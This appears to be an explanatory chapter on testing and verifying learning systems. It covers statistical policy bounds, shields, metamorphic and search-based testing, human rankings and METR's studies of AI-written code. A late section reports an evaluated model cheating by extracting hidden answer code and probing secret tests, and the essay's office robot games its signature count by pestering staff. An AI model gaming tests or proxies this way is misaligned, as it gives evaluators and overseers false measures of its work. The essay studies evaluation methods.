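| 30 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
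| 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The estimate is the same in all three cases, but the decision depends on the number of visits. With 20 visits, neither bound exceeds the old policy's 0.5, so the robot keeps the old policy. With 100, both bounds exceed it, and with 30, the two disagree. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) explains the difference and uses these methods to show business managers how a recommendation system would perform before they release it. The t-test assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, which may be false for a short log, whereas an exact bound doesn't rely on that approximation. An office that can easily reverse a bad update might accept the t-test, but the exact bound is the better choice when a mistake would do lasting harm.

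*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, published in March 2026, recommends looking at the whole confidence interval. A narrow interval above the current policy's value suggests that deployment is safe, while a wide one may mean that there is not enough data for a confident claim.

### When the log contains too little evidence

A log is most useful for evaluating a policy that behaves much like the old one. If the old policy had visited in the morning only 1% of the time, A would have a weight of 0.8/0.01 = 80. A log of 100 visits with one morning visit would still give an estimate of 0.8, but one with two morning visits would give 1.6, which is impossible for a success rate. The robot would need a log of more than 15,000 visits before the Hoeffding bound could show an improvement. If the old policy had never visited in the morning, the log would contain no evidence about A.

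Long tasks make this worse because the weights multiply. Suppose a job succeeds only if the robot chooses A ten times in a row. The new policy would succeed in about 10.7% of jobs (0.8¹⁰) and the old one in about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). A log of 1,000 jobs under the old policy would contain about one success on average, with a weight of about 110 (1.6¹⁰). More than a third of such logs would contain no success, so the estimated success rate for the new policy would be zero.

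In *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Guo (2017) confirms that the amount of data importance sampling needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. To reduce the number of decisions in each task, he uses policies that choose among longer courses of action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes another option, "doubly robust" estimators, which combine importance sampling with a model of the environment and can greatly reduce the variation in the estimates.

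The estimate is also reliable only if the world still works as it did when the robot recorded its log. If the manager has started working from home in the mornings, a thousand old entries will make the robot more confident in the wrong answer. Even an accurate estimate covers only the quantity in the log, which here is signatures. This proxy leaves out how people feel about the robot's visits.

### What 300 trials without a failure show

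Testers can also run the new policy in a controlled trial and count its failures. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A policy that fails 1% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. To support Leahy and colleagues' example of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving, a company would need about 3 million hours without an accident.

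Testers can easily end up with runs that are not independent. If a robot always does the same thing in the same situation, repeating the same ten errands 30 times produces 300 runs but only ten distinct trials. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

If the robot updates its policy after every errand, 300 errands test 300 different policies, and the office may use none of them tomorrow. The tester therefore has to freeze the policy during the count and, strictly, restart the count after each update. The limit also applies only to outcomes that the test oracle counts as failures, under conditions like those of the trial.

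### A shield for a policy nobody has verified

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues leave the learned policy unverified and put a verified component, the shield, between it and the outside world. The shield prevents forbidden actions, unlike a monitor that only reports violations.

To build a shield, engineers write safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements that use words such as "never" and "until". They also write a rough model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. A program then treats the problem as a game against the surroundings and finds the states from which the system can obey all the rules forever, whatever the surroundings do within the limits of the model. During operation, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in those states.

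One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Nobody knows how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the controller learns this by trial and error.

The shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank is not yet overflowing, but an open valve could add 6 litres before it may close again. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because a closed valve could let 3 litres drain away before it may reopen. The learned policy controls the valve when the level is between these limits.

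A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can replace an unsafe choice afterwards. The second method also works with a finished policy that engineers cannot change. In either case, the shield should stay in place after training, because the learner may still make unsafe choices if the shield has always corrected them.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations. A car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the learner's score was about the same as without it. Shielded learners also learned faster in the water-tank and grid-world tests. The shields for the car, grid-world and water-tank tests took about two seconds or less to build.

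These results come from favourable conditions. In the grid worlds, the model of the surroundings was exact. In Seaquest, the shield got its information directly from the game's simulator, while the learner worked from images of the screen. A shield on a physical machine would depend on sensors that can be wrong.

The guarantee also ends when the surroundings stop matching the model. If the tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres per second, the shield may be unable to keep it from running dry. Any such departure counts as a win for the system in the shield's construction, because the shield only has to work in surroundings that fit the model. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but consider it unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the surroundings.

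Even with a correct model, the shield enforces only the written rules. A controller trained to save energy might learn to keep just 5 litres in the tank overnight. The shield would allow this, although the household would have almost no hot water in the morning. The method also covers only rules against bad events. It can keep a robot out of a restricted room but cannot ensure that the robot eventually gets a signature.

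### An update that passes all three checks

The office robot from the first section learned from the number of signatures it collected per day and began to pester people. Suppose that under its new policy, it returns to a reluctant manager every ten minutes. The written rules forbid it from entering the restricted room or accepting a signature from someone without authority.

The model checker finds no way for the new plan to break either rule. The estimate from the log is 26 signatures a day, with a lower bound of 22, compared with 20 for the old policy, so the update passes the statistical rule. The shield has nothing to block. The managers are still annoyed, although all three results are correct.

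Once somebody complains, the office can add a rule that the robot may visit each person at most three times a day. A model checker and a shield can both apply this rule immediately if their models count visits. The statistical method needs a second quantity, such as complaints per day, and an upper limit on it. But the old policy seldom visited anyone more than twice, so the log contains little evidence about the complaints that frequent visits would cause. When an update introduces new behaviour like this, the office would learn more from a short trial with a few willing managers than from a longer log of the old policy.

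### Verifying once or re-validating continually

The main argument for verifying a system before use is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A model checker can find a dangerous sequence of actions before anyone is at risk, even if that sequence might take years to occur in operation. Checks during operation cover only what has happened, and may come too late.

The main case for continuing verification after deployment starts from Topcu and colleagues' warning in 2020 that a safety argument is useful only in the context it was made for. They want the argument to adapt continually as its context changes, in a way that everyone affected can follow, and to make clear what it does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to such changes. An autonomous system's surroundings may change suddenly or include adversaries, and a system with learned components may learn unsafe behaviour.

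According to Farrell and colleagues, the problem of assuring autonomous systems is still unresolved in 2026, and much current practice resembles the methods used for conventional machines that combine software and physical parts. One of their case studies shows why engineers combine checks made at different times. A spacecraft has to grasp debris with a robotic arm without hitting it. Researchers wrote 20 requirements, checked the system's design with a verification program and then monitored the system in a simulator and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Some requirements that the system seemed to meet in simulation exceeded what the hardware could do.

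This result is good evidence against relying on a single check, but weaker evidence for re-validating a system throughout its working life. The researchers found the gap on a test rig, so a more thorough check before launch could also have found it.

The two positions also have something in common. In Gordon's method, the agent re-verifies its plan after each change, so learning and verification continue together. Similarly, in the workshop report's case study of a household robot called Care-O-bot, users can create new behaviours from existing ones, and researchers provided tools to help verify them. Both approaches handle changes that the system or its user makes, but neither would detect that the building manager has renumbered the doors. To handle that, the office needs an assumption monitor like the one for the cruise control, and a rule that a broken assumption triggers a new check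 even if the robot has learned nothing.

Continual statistical approval also has a price. If each approval has a 5% chance of accepting an inadequate policy, the chance of accepting at least one grows with every update. Thomas and colleagues originally put the limit over k rounds at 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to

min{1, kδ}.

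For δ = 0.05 and 20 rounds, the original formula gives a limit of 10%. The corrected one gives 100%, which guarantees nothing, though Thomas adds that the true risk may be lower. To keep the total risk at 5% over 20 updates, the office could use δ = 0.0025 per update. With the Hoeffding bound, this requires exactly twice as much data for each update. An office that approves updates every night will soon run short of data, so it may do better to approve several changes together.

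Repeated checks against the same rules also don't keep the rules up to date. Topcu and colleagues expect people's idea of an acceptable level of assurance to change as they understand the benefits and risks better. An office's requirements can change much faster. If the company lowers the amount that a manager may approve alone, a robot that has learned nothing new will start collecting invalid signatures the next day. Re-verifying the robot against the old limit would not reveal the problem, so someone has to validate the rule again and tell the robot about the new limit.

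## Judging results when no complete success criterion exists

After a robot spends a week collecting signatures in an office, the staff may have a full record of where it went, whom it approached and how long it waited. They can check that the right people signed, but they have no rule for how long the robot may stand in a doorway or how close it may come to someone on the phone. This is the hardest form of the oracle problem, in which the tester can run the test but has no criterion for deciding which outcomes pass. Unlike in the tests with shortened instructions, nobody has a complete original to score the run against.

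A conventional program has one correct output for each input, but most chess positions allow several reasonable moves. In *Fundamental Considerations of Competence Assessment for Validation*, Knauf, Jantke and colleagues (1998) therefore define correct behaviour as a relation R, a set of pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable response to situation x. A system is consistent if every response it gives is acceptable under R, and complete if it has a response to every situation that R covers. Testers usually cannot check either property directly, because they have no access to R, and R may change over time.

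Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to assess a whole autonomous system. They add that engineers use existing test methods to check objectives they can state rigorously, so they would first have to formalise adequate success criteria. Until then, testers can get partial information about what is acceptable in four ways.

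| Method | What the tester supplies | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between runs | Pairs of related situations, and a rule for how the results should compare | The pairs that break the rule | A system can be consistently wrong |
| Search for demanding cases | A range of situations, and a graded measure of quality | The situations with the worst scores | The measure has no pass mark and may leave out what matters |
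| Human comparison | Recordings of two or more behaviours, and judges | A ranking | The best behaviour may still be unacceptable |
| Rubric | Questions to answer about each run, and judges | A score for each run | Judges interpret the questions differently |

### Relations between runs

A person who cannot say what the right result is may still know how it should change when the situation changes. Metamorphic testing turns this knowledge into a test oracle. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. Its central element is a metamorphic relation, which has the form

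input relation ⇒ output relation.

For example, if x₁ = −x₂, then x₁² must equal x₂². The tester runs the program on a source input, transforms that input into a follow-up input, runs the program again, and reports a failure if the two outputs violate the expected relation. The tester does not need to know the correct output for either input. One relation can be used to check any number of automatically generated tests.

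A tester could change the office robot's instruction from "Get the necessary signatures" to "Obtain the signatures this form needs" and expect the robot to visit the same people. Other relations require a different result. For example, if the purchase price rises above a manager's limit, the list of signatories should change.

Language is less exact than arithmetic, so some violations are false alarms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Terragni's group collected 191 relations for language tasks, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests broke the relation. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. In the rest, the transformation had accidentally changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. If the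 checked violations were typical, the real failure rate was closer to 11%. The tests changed only the text that the model had to process, not the description of the task, so they do not show how models react to a reworded instruction.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, came closer by rewording whole problems. They took 19 science and mathematics problems and produced eight versions of each, including a paraphrase, a shorter text and one with the facts in a different order. They scored each answer by its similarity to a reference solution, and called a response stable if rewording changed that score by less than 0.05. The table shows four of their seven models.

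| Model | Average score | Stable responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 79.6 |

Among these four, the more stable a model was, the lower it scored. A model that gives the same poor answer to every version satisfies the relation perfectly, so testers should not use stability alone to choose a system. The score is a weak measure of correctness, though, because a wrong answer can share many words with the reference. The percentages are also consistent with counts out of 152 (19 problems times all eight versions), which would include the unchanged text and a version with an added contrasting scenario that did not strictly preserve the meaning.

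### Comparing a robot's paths

In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) applied metamorphic testing to simulated robot arms. A neural network controls each arm directly from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick the apple". The usual oracle for such a task checks only the final state, for example whether the robot is holding the apple, so a robot that knocks over a cup in the process still passes.

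Valle and colleagues tested five relations. The robot's path should stay much the same if the tester

- replaces the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick"
- adds an object far from the target
- changes the brightness of the light.

The path should change noticeably if the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple". If the tester moves the apple, the path should change roughly in proportion.

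The researchers compared paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but without turning back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both reach the end. The robot never repeats a movement exactly, so the tester has to choose how much difference to tolerate. Valle and colleagues tried three tolerances on 9,320 pairs of runs. They started only from runs that had passed the final-state check, and applied that check again to each follow-up run.

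| Tolerance | Failed the final-state check only | Broke the relation only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 1,498 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 3,034 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 4,143 |

Depending on the tolerance, 77%, 48% or 25% of pairs broke a relation. These rates are weak evidence about the robots, because the researchers had set the tolerances at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. Violation rates near 80%, 50% and 20% were therefore expected. The cases that only the relations detected are more informative, since many involved collisions, unsteady movements or needlessly long paths even though the object ended up in the right place.

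A violation is only a possible fault, since two different paths to the apple may be equally good. A tester can set a less arbitrary tolerance by giving the robot the same instruction many times and measuring how much the runs differ. If they already differ by 0.15 metres, a 0.15-metre difference after changing the verb is no evidence that the verb mattered.

### Searching for demanding cases

When a tester can grade a single run, even roughly, a program can look for the situations where the system does worst. According to Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), a good test scenario makes the system violate one of its requirements, and researchers have used evolutionary search to find such scenarios for lane-keeping systems. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) use a search to look for faults in agents that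 learned by trial and error.

Leaving the lane is an obvious failure. If a goal has no such limit, the search can use a graded measure of quality instead. In an office, the measure might be the shortest distance between the robot and any person during a run. The tester also describes what may vary, such as the width of the corridor, the number of people in it and the position of a trolley. An evolutionary search then works in rounds:

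1. Run the robot in 20 random situations and record the shortest distance in each.
2. Keep the five situations with the smallest distances.
3. Combine features of these five, make small random changes, and run the robot in the new situations.
4. Repeat until the distances stop falling.

The robot's closest distance to a person might fall from 0.9 metres in the first round to 0.2 metres in the last, where a trolley in a narrow corridor forces the robot towards two people who are talking. The search has reduced thousands of possible runs to a few recordings that people can watch and judge, but it has not shown that 0.2 metres is too close. With two measures, such as distance and delivery time, the program can keep every situation unless another one is worse on both. The tester then also sees cases where the robot kept its distance but took half an hour to make the delivery.

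This way of testing agents dates from a 2009 paper, whose later journal version is *Evolutionary testing of autonomous software agents*. The paper notes that an autonomous agent may react differently to the same input at different times, because its goals and knowledge can change. A search may therefore rate a situation as demanding because of one unlucky run. To avoid this, the tester can restore the robot's memory before each run and repeat the worst cases.

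The result also depends on the measure. People may not mind a robot that passes slowly behind them at 0.2 metres, but may object to one that waits in front of them at 1.5 metres. Some of the situations the search finds may be too strange to matter, such as five people lying in a corridor. Because the search concentrates on bad cases, its results do not show how common they are. If 50 of 1,000 runs look unacceptable, that does not mean the failure rate in normal use is 5%. To find out whether the search was worthwhile, the tester can run another 1,000 random situations and compare the worst of them with the worst the search found.

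### Comparing behaviours in pairs

Judges who cannot define good behaviour can often say which of two recordings they prefer. The BASALT competition, first held in 2021, relied on this to evaluate agents on four tasks in the building game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals, and building a house in the style of a village. Each task had a short written description but no reward function, because nobody could write a program that recognises a scenic waterfall. Competitors could train their agents on recordings of people doing the tasks. Human judges watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance, and the organisers turned those choices into ratings.

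The organisers used a rating method called TrueSkill. The older Bradley–Terry model shows the principle more simply. It gives each competitor i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose an office compares three versions of its robot. Judges prefer A to B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and B to C in 20 of 30. A is therefore twice as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C. Only the ratios matter, so we can set the strengths to 4, 2 and 1. The model then predicts that judges will prefer A to C in 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of comparisons, although nobody has compared those two versions yet.

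The office can test this prediction. Suppose the judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 20 of 30 comparisons. The model then gives all three versions the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, although the judges have a two-to-one preference each time. This can happen if A is faster than B, B is more polite than C, and C interrupts fewer people than A. A single strength for each version cannot represent such preferences, so the tester should publish the results for each pair as well as the ranking.

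A ranking also has no pass mark, so Version A may win most of its comparisons and still annoy everyone. Adding recordings of a competent human assistant and of a robot the office has already rejected would give the scale two reference points.

Sifakis and Harel suggest using human performance as the standard. In their "replacement game", an agent takes over a person's role in an organisation and succeeds if a human tester cannot detect the replacement. This avoids having to list what a good assistant does, but a robot that never loses a form would fail for being too reliable. Knauf and colleagues similarly argue that if an arithmetic program behaved like a human expert, that would usually be a strong sign that it was wrong. Comparing the quality of the work, as BASALT did, avoids this problem because an agent can beat the human.

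### Rubrics and agreement beyond chance

A rubric divides a judgement into separate questions, such as "Did the robot interrupt a conversation?" and "Did it leave when asked?" People or language models answer these questions for each run. Unlike a ranking, the answers show what went wrong.

The rule for combining the answers can matter as much as the answers. If a run passes only when it has none of five faults, and each fault independently occurs in 20% of runs, then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of runs pass. If the test checked for ten such faults, about 11% of the same robot's runs would pass.

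Judges may also interpret the questions differently. The simplest check is to give two judges the same runs and count how often they agree, but some agreement occurs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if each judge had given the same proportion of passes and failures at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

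Suppose two judges agree on 86 of 100 errands. If each approves half of them, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.72. If each approves 90%, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is 0.22. In the second case, the judges agree mostly because both approve nearly everything, and they seldom identify the same bad errands. Ji and colleagues' human annotator matched a language model on 85 of 100 labels, but kappa therefore can't be calculated without also knowing how often each of them used each label.

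In the robot-arm experiment, two automatic judges, the final-state check and the relations, agreed on 5,553 of the 9,320 pairs (60%) at a tolerance of 0.2 metres. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so kappa is about 0.19. That would be poor for two people answering the same question, but here it mainly reflects that the final-state check measures where the object ended up and the relations measure how the robot moved, which is a good reason to use both.

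Testers can get agreement more easily from language models than from people, because they can run the same model twice. But two copies may agree because they make the same mistake. It is more useful to compare the model's judgements with those of several people on a sample of test runs, including enough bad runs to show whether the model detects them.

### Code that passes its tests but is not accepted

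Software is well suited to comparing automatic checks with human review because it has both. Developers write tests for a change to a program, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model could not see the original developers' tests.

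It passed those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions using five yes-or-no questions about possible faults. They judged a submission acceptable only if it had none of these faults, and all 15 had at least one.

| Fault | Share of the 11 that failed the tests (%) | Share of the 4 that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100 | 25 |
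| Too few tests of its own | 91 | 100 |
| Poor documentation | 89 | 75 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73 | 75 |
| Other problems with code quality | 64 | 50 |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the code did its main job, but code that passed had the other faults about as often as code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing submission acceptable, about a third of the time the original task took. The sample is very small. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were acceptable, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and these projects have unusually high standards.

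A follow-up in March 2026 addressed several of these weaknesses. METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted months or years earlier, and they accepted about 68% of those.

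METR used that figure to correct for the maintainers' strictness. If they accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The acceptance rate was about 24 points below the rate of passing the automatic tests with this correction, and about 35 points below without it. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This is much stronger evidence than the 2025 result. It may understate the gap, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault among the test-passing submissions a year earlier.

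The correction allows for maintainers rejecting good changes but not for their accepting bad ones. Suppose 40% of a model's changes are good, and maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They accept 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 33% of all changes, and dividing by 0.68 gives an adjusted score of 49%, nine points too high. The 47 human changes cannot be used to detect this error because their projects had accepted all of them. Kappa would not help either, because when one of two judges has approved everything, observed and chance agreement are equal and kappa is 0 regardless of the other's judgments. A future study could test for the error by including some changes that the projects had originally rejected.

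METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work. Each model had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults, and newer models may do better. The evidence that acceptance is improving more slowly than test scores is weak, because the difference is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

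Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this problem in a small sample and found it in one of 27 tasks. A test suite can therefore reject some acceptable work and approve a lot of unacceptable work, and its overall pass rate does not show how often either happens.

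### One model with three time horizons

The coding studies lacked a criterion for the quality of the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) had a similar difficulty with how a model reached its results, while measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the measure is not how long a model can keep working.

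GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored such runs.

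| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

To see where the differences come from, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, completes four honestly, fails four and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those runs out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which this rate crosses 50%, so changing the rule changes the horizon. In METR's data, leaving out the runs with cheating also removed all the results for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

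METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure seems best for a user who needs the work done within the rules. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that takes a forbidden shortcut might have managed without it. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for skill at breaking tests, which matters to someone worried about security but not to someone who wants a working program. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the remaining tasks are typical, which they were not here.

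METR believes that the exact wording of a task and the prompts in the agent software can influence the rate of cheating. It based its overall judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

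### When judges have conflicting standards

One objection to human review is that it only replaces the missing criterion with the judges' own unstated criteria. Maintainers disagree about whether to reject code for its style. A manager who likes quick service prefers the robot that knocks, while a colleague next door prefers the one that waits. If the office replaced its judges, the ranking might change even though the robots had not.

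Knauf and colleagues accept much of this. Testers cannot compare the system with R, so they compare it with what a team of experts considers acceptable. They can then certify only that the system is at least as competent as that team. The result applies only to those experts, the questions they asked and the way the testers evaluated the answers. Experts rarely agree completely on difficult subjects, so Knauf and colleagues recommend a statistical evaluation.

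Testers can measure this disagreement and publish it with the result. Suppose ten people rate two robots from 1 to 5. All ten give the waiting robot a 3, while five give the knocking robot a 5 and five give it a 1. Both robots average 3, but the office could use the waiting robot everywhere, whereas the knocking robot would please half the staff and annoy the rest. Knauf and colleagues also object to a single average because it does not show which part of the system's behaviour developers should improve.

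Judges can disagree because they are careless or because they have different standards. A tester can tell which by showing them some of the same recordings again a few weeks later. If a judge often reverses a verdict, their standard is unstable or the question is unclear. If two judges each repeat their own verdicts but contradict each other, they are applying different standards. METR's 2026 study suggests that the form of the question also matters. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes as they stood, but rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. Much of their disagreement with the original decisions was therefore about final details.

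This reply does not fully answer the objection, because measuring disagreement reveals only the standards on which judges differ. If every judge watches a recording that ends when the robot delivers the form, none of them will notice that it left a second document in the café, and they will all reach the same wrong verdict. Including people with different roles, such as a cleaner or a visitor, makes a shared oversight less likely but cannot rule it out.

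When people want different things from a system, more ratings cannot settle whose preference it should follow, so someone with authority has to decide. For example, an office can let each manager choose whether a robot may knock on that manager's door. The robot then has a rule to follow, and a tester can check that part of its behaviour without asking a panel of raters.
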